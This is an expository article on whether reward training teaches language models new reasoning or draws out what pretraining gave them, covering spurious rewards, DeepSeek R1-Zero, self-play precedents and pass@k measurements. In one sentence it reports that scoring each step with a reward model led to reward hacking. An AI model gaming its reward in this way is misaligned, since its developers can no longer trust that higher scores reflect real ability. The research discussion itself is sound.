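Liu and colleagues also changed what a Llama model had learned before reinforcement learning. They continued its pretraining on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text, and then on NuminaMath, a set of competition problems with solutions. They then trained each version with a modified form of GRPO and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks.

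| Starting model | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | MATH-500 before (%) | MATH-500 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| With FineMath | 6.0 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 38.0 |
| With FineMath and NuminaMath | 0.1 | 20.7 | 0.6 | 50.0 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The model in the last row had just trained on many worked solutions, yet it scored almost zero before training with reward and then gained the most. Evidently a model can score near zero despite having learned something useful, so a large gain from reward doesn't mean that the reward supplied the knowledge.

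### Gains from wrong rewards

If a reward only brings out existing ability, it might not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with several deliberately bad rewards. Rewarding answers at random raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for the correct reward. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution added 24.1 points, and rewarding the model merely for putting an answer in a box added 13.8.

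Random rewards should achieve nothing on average, because they push each answer up as often as down. *Spurious Rewards* argues that GRPO's clipping makes these pushes unequal. Suppose clipping stops an update once a token's probability has moved by 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 can then rise to 0.024 or fall to 0.016. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping limits only the downward push. Over many updates, common tokens gain at the expense of rare ones. The paper concludes that this amplifies habits from pretraining even when the reward contains no information.

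In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is reasoning by writing code, but this habit doesn't explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles and found that correct rewards made the model use code less often, while random rewards had no significant effect.

The effect also depends heavily on the model. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the open model Olmo2-7B improved only with correct rewards, and a Llama chat model needed rewards that carried some information about the right answer. The accuracy of the reward therefore matters for some models. However, *Mirage or Method?* reports gains from spurious rewards for Llama on two types of puzzle, so the effect isn't confined to the Qwen family.

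A more damaging objection is that the starting score may understate what the model could already do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, about 71% after training on random rewards, and about 79% after training on correct rewards. Liu and colleagues tested the model before training and measured 50.6% with Qwen's standard prompt template and 69.0% with no template. Removing a few words from the prompt helped almost as much as training on random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%. It also reports that about 20% of the model's answers on this benchmark ended in repetition, which can prevent the model from giving a final answer.

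Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that what it calls a spurious prompt improved the score by 19.4% over the default one. In a critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few examples, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with better reasoning. The problem also affects newer models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on one such model, found that the quality and length of the examples in a prompt can substantially change a base model's reasoning scores.

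These figures support elicitation in a limited sense, because the ability was already there and even a random reward could bring it out. But much of what the reward brought out was answering properly under an unsuitable prompt. An experiment like this can't establish where long or difficult reasoning comes from.

Another possibility is that the model has memorised the MATH problems, which are public. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contaminated training data makes such results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. During training on spurious rewards, the model got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions, which the paper attributes to the retrieval of memorised solutions. However, its method assumes part of this conclusion, because it treats any question the model got wrong before training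 and right afterwards as leaked.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require memorisation. It argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly makes the model's choices less varied, which can help a model whose most likely answers are already good. The team believes its training problems were not in Qwen2.5-Math's data, because Alibaba's list of sources doesn't include them, but this is only weak evidence that the test problems were absent too. Memorisation probably contributed to the Qwen results, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all of them.

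### Gains without training

A cleaner test leaves the base model's parameters alone and changes only how it produces an answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by favouring answers that the base model already considers likely. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of a whole answer *y*, their method aims to draw answers from

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

where α is greater than 1. This differs from making each token choice more cautious. Suppose 60% of a model's answers start with A and then split equally between six continuations, while the other 40% start with B and all continue in the same way. With α = 4 applied to one token at a time, the model would start with A about 84% of the time. Applied to whole answers, the same power favours B, because 0.4⁴ is 0.0256, while the six answers that start with A have a combined weight of only 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006. The method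 would then pick B about 98% of the time. In effect, it avoids openings that look promising but lead to many scattered, unlikely answers.

Nobody can compute this for every possible answer, so the method approximates it. It repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and keeps or rejects the new version, based largely on its probability under the base model. Karan and Du report that the method's single-answer accuracy matched, and sometimes beat, that of a state-of-the-art reward-trained model, without further training or a checker. If that held generally, reinforcement learning would be a resource-intensive way to make a model choose answers it already favoured. A later test on harder problems, described below, suggests that the result doesn't hold generally.

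Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked what a reasoning model has that its base model lacks. They sorted reasoning into categories of behaviour using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recurring features. They then let the base model write the answer and used signals derived from the reasoning model to decide when to activate each behaviour. If this hybrid scores nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already be capable of these behaviours, and training mostly taught it when to use them. The team concludes that this is largely what reward teaches, but finds that models trained by distillation learn something fundamentally different. However, the hybrid depends on guidance from a trained model, and deciding when to check a step or change course can be a large part of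 solving a hard problem.

Sometimes the base model needs much less guidance. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) fixed only the first two tokens of each answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with rewards. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

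To find these openings without using correct answers, the team took 20 that the base model was likely to write, sampled 16 answers from each on 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often. Reinforcement learning makes the same openings more likely. In Olmo it raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the base and trained models differed most in the first two tokens. Fixing the opening had about the same effect as 100 steps of training for Olmo and 50 for Qwen, and further training with the opening fixed added little.

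"Okay" has this effect because of the text that followed it in training, rather than its meaning. The word opens 83% of the reasoning examples that other models had written for Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and repeated the stage. When they made the new model start with "Chicken", it scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

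This is strong evidence for elicitation in models like Olmo, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on the base model. None of the openings the team tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Olmo had already trained on machine-written reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so the reward could select a style the model already knew. That explanation is harder to apply to R1-Zero, because its base model's data ends two months before OpenAI released o1-preview and so can't have contained many examples from models of that kind. Any reasoning text R1-Zero drew on was probably spread more thinly through its data and more often written by people.

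### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied the same test to several of these explanations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with zero RL, then compared the trained model with the base model on all 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIME contests. They removed 2022 and 2023 contest problems from the training set. They sampled 16 answers per problem, each at most 8,192 tokens long. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

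The main experiment runs both models side by side and compares their most likely next tokens at each position. The base model samples the next token as usual unless these differ, in which case the answer takes the trained model's top token and both models continue from there. The top tokens differed at about 4% of positions. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%.

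| Method on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Sharpened sampling at selected positions | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| "Alright", then the base model's own likeliest token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Sharpened sampling recovered none of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also ran Karan and Du's original method, with α = 4, on the 2024 and 2025 contests. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% and 13.8%, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% when it always chose the most likely token. On the easier MATH-500, the method improved scores by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models, but the trained models remained about 10 points ahead. The method may work better for shorter solutions. On AIME, it increased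 the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

The opening word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. That is a large effect for one word, but much smaller than the one Wang, Dravid and colleagues found with the same word in a larger Qwen3 model. They gave their models almost four times as many tokens and trained their Qwen model for 300 steps on MATH, whereas Zhang's team trained on a different set of problems and kept the checkpoint from step 460. An opening may be able to replace a small amount of reinforcement learning but not a larger amount. The difference in model size could also explain the gap.

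After the same opening, the trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain. Most of these choices look ordinary. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the 9,099 changes were to content words, for example by rephrasing. Only 2.6% involved opening and pause words such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re".

The timing of a pause evidently matters more than the pause itself. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, and the base model 0.3 times. But when the team made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, its score fell to 4.5%. When the team combined such a rule with "Alright", the score fell to 0.3%. In one successful answer, the trained model wrote "Wait" right after a total and then checked for double counting. A rule that inserts the word after a formula does so whether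 or not anything there needs checking.

The study clearly supports elicitation in one respect. The base model wrote almost all of each successful answer, including most of the algebra and arithmetic, so it didn't need new skills for those parts. Results were similar on MATH-500, where the hybrid recovered 87% to 107% of the gain in two sizes of Qwen3 and a small Llama model.

But choosing the token at 4% of positions is substantial help. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each. Each choice also affects everything that follows, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. The hybrid's results therefore don't show that the base model could have solved the problems alone.

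The team couldn't extract the missing choices from the base model's preferences. At the positions where the models disagreed, using the base model's most likely token recovered less than a third of what the trained model's token added after the opening. The base model's confidence indicates fairly well where training will change its choices, but not which token to write there. The trained model learned that from the reward, since it had no worked solutions to copy. Whether this counts as a new ability or better use of an old one depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 61.6%, about the same as the trained model's 61.4%. Yue and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in other models. The hybrid solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

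## What people still supply, and the case for leaving human text out

Zero RL removes worked solutions from one stage of training, but people still supply nearly everything else. Their biggest contribution is the pretraining text, which let the base model write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges.

DeepSeek also had to find a good enough base model. It first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Only models with at least 32 billion parameters improved substantially. AIME was DeepSeek's main validation set, the test it used to compare designs during development. If that set included the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's score on them is probably a little inflated, because DeepSeek would have favoured designs that happened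 to do well on them.

### Instructions, questions and graders

R1-Zero's prompt describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer. The format reward reinforced this order, though the prompt doesn't specify how to reason. R1-Zero therefore can't be credited with the idea of thinking before it answers, but it could work out for itself how long to think and what to write.

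People also supplied the questions. DeepSeek lists 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 17,000 in programming, plus 8,000 bug-fixing tasks that may already be counted in the programming total. The run seems to have used more. It had 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 in total, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, so the published list may be incomplete or describe a different run.

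The mathematics questions average only 122 tokens, but each one took human work to write. Someone chose a problem with a definite answer, worked the answer out, and judged that contestants of a certain level could find it. Because the questions come from a wide range of contests, they already span many levels of difficulty. Some of the logic puzzles took less human effort because programs generated them.

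Graders can take a lot of work too. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest programming problems while building R1, but the original test cases weren't public. It had one of its earlier models write programs that generate tests, then used correct submissions to throw out faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that catch mistakes. DeepSeek could trust these machine-generated tests only because it already had solutions that it knew to be right or wrong.

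Finally, people decided how training would proceed. DeepSeek chose when to double R1-Zero's length limit, and Ring-Zero's developers raised theirs on a fixed schedule. None of these inputs shows a model how to solve a particular problem, but people had arranged R1-Zero's training to make success likely.

### What the base model had read

The peer review of *DeepSeek-R1* raised other AI models as another possible source of teaching. DeepSeek denied that R1 had copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but a base model can still pick up a style of reasoning from machine-written solutions on web pages, even if nobody fine-tunes it on them. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text, even in the final phase of pretraining.

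Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is a fairly limited endorsement, since outsiders can't inspect the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it also obtains proprietary datasets under licence, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* mentions only web pages and e-books. DeepSeek may have been referring to other models, or the licensed data may be books. A critique presented in Springer Nature Research Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls the disclosure of training data opaque.

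In one experiment, DeepSeek applied zero RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

This is good evidence that zero RL doesn't depend on a base model that has read the output of reasoning models like o1. The base model may still have learned from the output of older chat models, which had been writing step-by-step solutions for years. The experiment also suggests that the pretraining text may matter a lot. DeepSeek's earlier 7-billion-parameter model made no real progress on AIME, while this one, specialised in mathematics, scored nearly three times as high as its instruction-tuned version. Size can't explain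 the contrast, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Why R1 got worked examples

R1-Zero could already reason well when DeepSeek wrote a few thousand worked examples for R1. DeepSeek describes its motive as mainly "product-driven". R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid personal pronouns, and DeepSeek thought users would find reasoning in the first person more intuitive and engaging. It also wanted R1 to stick to one language.

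The examples were R1-Zero's own solutions, rewritten in a conversational style set by human annotators. R1's voice, which sounds like someone talking to themselves and saying "Hmm", is therefore partly a design decision. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it isn't a sign of humanlike intelligence. R1-Zero's output is better evidence of untaught reasoning.

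After fine-tuning on the examples, the base model followed instructions better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6%) but did worse on the Chinese mathematics Olympiad (58.0% against 88.1%). DeepSeek attributes the lower Olympiad score to the small number of examples. A round of reinforcement learning then raised that score to 73.9%, still below R1-Zero's. The examples may not be the only reason for the remaining gap, because this round also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, and DeepSeek found in a separate test that this reward slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors".

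### The "Era of Experience"

Some researchers think even R1-Zero depends far too much on people. Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, take this view in their 2025 essay "The Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning primarily from experience, and that experience will ultimately far outpace the human data used to train today's systems. Such an agent would keep learning after its release, adapting to its surroundings for months or years with the help of a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of its actions.

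Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built from people's knowledge. He compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source, in an interview with *WIRED* cited in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. Tang and colleagues accept that pretraining knowledge limits what their model can learn, while Silver wants to remove that limit.

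Sutton criticizes language models as much for when they learn as for what they learn from. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page, reports that Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns is an approximation it must keep updating. A language model with fixed parameters can't do that. Ordinary networks also tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton considers "totally curable".

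Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes him saying the company aims for an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In June, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it would train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres. By September the company was valued at $5 billion and had added six people it calls cofounders, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn says it plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. The valuation shows that investors take Silver's record seriously, but the case for the method still depends mostly on those programs.

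### The precedent in games

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with the rules of Go and random moves. Silver and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2017 that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had also started from human games.

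AlphaZero then applied one method to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match reported in *Science* in 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6, and drew the rest.

These results are the best evidence that human examples can be unnecessary, and even a handicap. They don't show that learning from human examples limits a system to human-level performance, because AlphaGo started from them and still beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero also used a different network and search from the version that played Lee, so its 100–0 win over that version doesn't measure the harm done by human games alone.

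More recently, a team from Princeton University and the Warsaw University of Technology trained simulated agents with networks of up to 1,024 layers, where most reinforcement learning uses two to five. In one task, a humanoid figure had to reach a target. With 4 layers, it threw itself towards the target. With 16, it learned to walk upright, and with 256, it learned to vault over a wall in its way (The Decoder, *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour*). The team had given it no human movements to copy and no hand-written reward for walking or jumping.

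Performance improved by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task, while traditional reinforcement learning methods gained nothing from the extra depth. The experiment supports Silver and Sutton's claim that experience can produce skills nobody demonstrated. But it took place entirely in simulation, and vaulting a wall is very different from proving a theorem. Sutton himself argues that no simulator can match the world, which would make success in one limited evidence of what an agent could learn outside it. Go is an exception, because a program that knows the rules can simulate the game perfectly.

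### The first success

If every answer in a group is wrong, the group gives "no learning signal whatsoever", as Kambhampati told Science News, so learning can't start until an attempt succeeds. The table shows the effect for groups of 16, the size used in R1-Zero's training, and for the run's total of about 5.3 million answers. It assumes a constant success rate, but in practice early successes would raise it.

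| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Expected successes in 5.3 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% | 830,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 53,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 5,300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 5 |
| 3 in 100 billion | practically none | 0.0002 |

The first row uses R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME at the start of training, with every problem treated as equally hard. Real problems vary in difficulty, so fewer groups would contain a success, but a good base model clearly gets plenty of rewards from the beginning.

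The last row is a generous estimate for a language model that starts from random numbers. Such a model picks almost evenly from its vocabulary, which might contain 100,000 tokens. Suppose the grader accepts any reply that contains three particular tokens in a row, such as the start of a box, the right number and the end of the box. The chance of this at any given position is 1 in 10^15. A reply of 32,768 tokens offers about that many positions, so the expected number of successes in the whole run is

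$$5.3 \times 10^{6} \times 32{,}768 \times 10^{-15} \approx 0.0002$$

A developer would need almost 6,000 runs of this size to expect one success. If the answer required ten specific tokens instead of three, the chance would shrink by a factor of 10^35.

Rewarding smaller steps would help at first. A developer could teach the answer format separately, and the model could then guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right about one time in a thousand. But a lucky guess contains no reasoning to strengthen, so the update would make only that number and the random text before it more likely. Pretraining solves both problems because the model succeeds often enough for the reward to be useful, and its successful answers contain steps related to the question.

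### Why a board game is different

If two Go players choose legal moves at random, they will play terribly, but the game will end and a program can determine the winner. One player in each game therefore earns a reward from the start. The opponent then improves along with the learner, which keeps the success rate near one half, where a win-or-lose reward carries the most information. The difficulty of a mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability in this way, so a weak model may rarely earn a reward.

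AlphaGo Zero also got much more feedback from each attempt. It played slightly fewer games than R1-Zero wrote answers, but before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Its network learned to predict the outcome of this search at every position, as well as the winner of the game, whereas R1-Zero received one mark for an answer of many thousands of tokens. AlphaGo Zero could run these simulations because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move leads to.

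Self-play makes more of a difference than the board game itself. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess puzzles, where a model earns a reward only if it finds every move of the solution. Although they wrote the moves with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, they still pretrained the models on human games and fine-tuned them on generated lines of play before using any reward. Even so, the models rarely solved the hardest puzzles. Shen and colleagues consider learning from experience alone impractical for language models for now, because there are so many possible actions and a random model would seldom earn a reward.

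### Easier tasks and denser feedback

Supporters of learning from experience can reply that a randomly initialized model should start with tasks easier than Olympiad problems. It could set these tasks itself, beginning with some that it solves by chance and making them harder as it improves, so that its success rate stays near one half, as in self-play. This seems feasible for short programs in a simple programming language, since many random programs will run and produce output to learn from.

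An agent that learned to reason without human text would still have difficulty understanding a question written in English. The meaning of a word is a convention among people, so an agent can't discover it without access to people or to something they have written. It might work out arithmetic alone, but not what "clips" are or that "altogether" means it should add. It could learn language by talking with people, as children do, but then people would be teaching it.

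Another reply is to get more feedback from each attempt. The simulated humanoid learned this way, through contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to tell whether an action belongs to a path that leads to a particular place. An agent that misses its target still ends up somewhere, so a failed attempt can teach it how to reach that place. Something similar could work in formal mathematics, where any sequence of valid steps proves some statement, though usually an uninteresting one. The method wouldn't help a model that writes random tokens, because they don't lead to anything useful to reach again.

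DeepSeek tried to give its language model denser feedback by using a reward model to score each step of a solution. This led to the usual reward hacking, and it was also hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

World models are a more promising answer. An agent that predicts what will happen next can check every prediction against what happens, whether or not it earns a reward. This is much like pretraining, with the agent's own observations in place of human text. The arithmetic above therefore counts against training a randomly initialized language model on final answers alone. Silver and Sutton don't propose that, so the arithmetic doesn't show that their approach would fail.

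Their approach could still require a very large amount of training. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The teenager benefits from evolution, years of moving around in the world, and an instructor. Human text gives a language model a similar head start, so it needs much less training than it would to learn everything from scratch.

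Shen and colleagues trained chess models with different splits of computing power between pretraining on human games and reinforcement learning. When the total was small, the best split gave nearly all of it to pretraining. As the total grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter model. This fits a mild version of Silver and Sutton's prediction, in which experience becomes more important as computing gets cheaper, but all of these models began with human games.

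## Whether reward training solves problems the base model could not

A model that solves more problems on the first attempt after training may only have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their reward-trained versions many attempts at each problem, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the base models matched or overtook them when both had enough attempts.

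Yue and colleagues argue that reward training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. On some problems, only the base model's samples contain a correct solution. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and researchers on both sides of the dispute have responded to its result in later studies.

### How a base model can overtake its trained version

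Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on a test in one attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, pass@k (%) | Trained model, pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 59.4 |
| 16 | 27.6 | 60.0 |
| 46 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| 64 | 72.6 | 60.0 |
| 256 | 99.4 | 60.0 |

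The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer. But it can no longer solve 40% of the problems, and the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts per problem.

The reward encourages this trade-off because it depends on the average success of single attempts. No longer solving 40% of the problems lowers that average by only 0.8 percentage points, while the gains on the other 60% raise it by nearly 53. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain Yue's result this way in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They think training brings success on some problems closer to certain and, as a side effect, makes success on others less likely.

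GRPO does little to prevent such losses. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, only 28% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one right answer. The other 72% provide no reward signal, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same parameters.

A trained model can appear to have lost the ability to solve problems that it still solves occasionally. If it solved the remaining problems once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@256 would be 69%, and it would need more than 4,000 attempts per problem to match the base model's 99%.

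Distillation seems to avoid this narrowing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that in Yue's tests a model distilled from R1 stayed well above its base model even at large *k*. We would expect this if the teacher's solutions contain steps that the student would rarely find alone. The result also suggests that some training can beat a base model's pass@k at large *k*.

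Some studies find that reward-trained models keep their lead over their base versions. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared four models before and after training on questions drawn from expert discussions. Three of them, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, stayed clearly ahead of their base versions as the number of attempts grew, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank. The paper concludes that the larger models had acquired stronger reasoning. But the comparison stopped at 16 attempts, so it doesn't show whether their lead would last to 256. In the invented example, the base model is still more than 30 points behind at 16 attempts.

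### Lucky guesses

Pass@k usually counts an attempt as a success if the final answer is right, however the model reached it. With hundreds of attempts, lucky guesses can greatly inflate the score. A program that guessed AIME answers at random, with a one-in-1,000 chance of being right each time, would on average "solve" 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, and 64% with 1,024. Real models don't guess evenly across the possible answers, so they may get more or fewer right by luck.

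Lucky guesses help both models, but they may help the base model more. If reward training makes a model's answers more alike, the trained model tries fewer different guesses in the same number of attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, check the reasoning as well as the answer, and conclude that reward training encourages correct reasoning. Checking both measures ability better than checking the answer alone, but it is harder because someone has to judge thousands of chains of thought. If another model judges them, its mistakes affect the result.

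*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* provides direct evidence that rare successes are often accidental. It examined problems that a small Qwen model had failed in all of its first eight attempts. Some of the answers that later earned a reward contained no valid reasoning. On a geometry problem that required using parallel lines and a right angle, the model wrote only "40" in a box, which happened to be correct.

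Training on such guesses can also damage the model. When only one answer in a group of eight succeeds, it has an advantage of +2.65, so GRPO strongly reinforces whatever the model wrote, even a bare guess. The researchers trained models on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems improved it too, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes below the base model's level.

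### Short training runs

Another possibility is that most experiments end before the model would start discovering new solutions. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue this in *ProRL*, claiming that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, while many academic experiments run for a few hundred.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, give an example of how a short run can mislead. Their small Qwen model seemed to stop improving within 600 steps because the training schedule had reduced the size of each update to almost nothing. The share of correct answers, regardless of format, was 30.0% for the starting model and 30.8% after the short run. It reached 40.8% after they trained for another 2,000 steps with updates of constant size.

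So a plateau in a short run is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit. But to show that the later gains were discoveries, the team would have had to check whether the starting model could solve the same problems given many attempts.

### Whether hundreds of attempts count

Even if every success were genuine, people could still disagree about whether one success in 256 attempts amounts to an ability. A language model gives some probability to practically every sequence of tokens, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a correct solution to any problem that has one. If a single success counted as an ability no matter how many attempts it took, no training could ever add an ability.

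Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose counting only what a model can produce within a practical budget, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation works within that support, while discovery, which they call capability creation, extends it. This distinction depends on the budget, so any claim of discovery has to state how many attempts the base model had.

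Wang, Li and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model succeeds in fewer than about 2.3% of attempts. This limit comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after 128 attempts without a success, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/128. They consider a problem feasible if the rate is at least 12.5%, an average of one success in eight attempts.

By this standard, every problem in the invented example is beyond the base model, although 256 attempts would solve 99% of them. Training has made 60% of the problems feasible, so Wang, Li and colleagues would see a large gain in capability, whereas a comparison at 256 attempts shows a large loss. Their limit for what counts as impossible is also rather strict, because a model with a 2% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts.

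The better standard depends on how the answers will be used. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes, so pass@256 is a useful measure there, but someone who asks a medical question can't tell which of 256 answers is right. Allowing many attempts is more informative for explaining where reasoning comes from, because it indicates whether the reward had any correct answers to select from at the start of training.

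### Combining skills

Ordinary base models are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely tell which skills they had before reward training. Several teams have therefore designed tasks in which they control the necessary skills. Shen and colleagues summarise three of these studies. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that reward training combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that models failed completely on some problems but succeeded on others through "grokking", a sudden improvement after a long period without progress. Zhang and colleagues (December 2025) studied how the training stages interact and also found that the effect of reward training depends on the kind of problem.

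Wang, Li and colleagues suggest how new abilities could arise from old skills. Suppose a solution has several steps, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Steps in the solution | 30% success per step | 70% success per step | 95% success per step |
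|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 17% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 2.8% | 60% |
| 20 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.08% | 36% |

Wang, Li and colleagues use the example of a five-step problem. If training raises the success rate on each step from 30% to 70%, the success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 17%. They describe this change from infeasible to feasible as a new capability. Yet the base model, at 0.24% per attempt, has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. If the base model is allowed enough attempts, the same improvement counts as eliciting an ability it already had.

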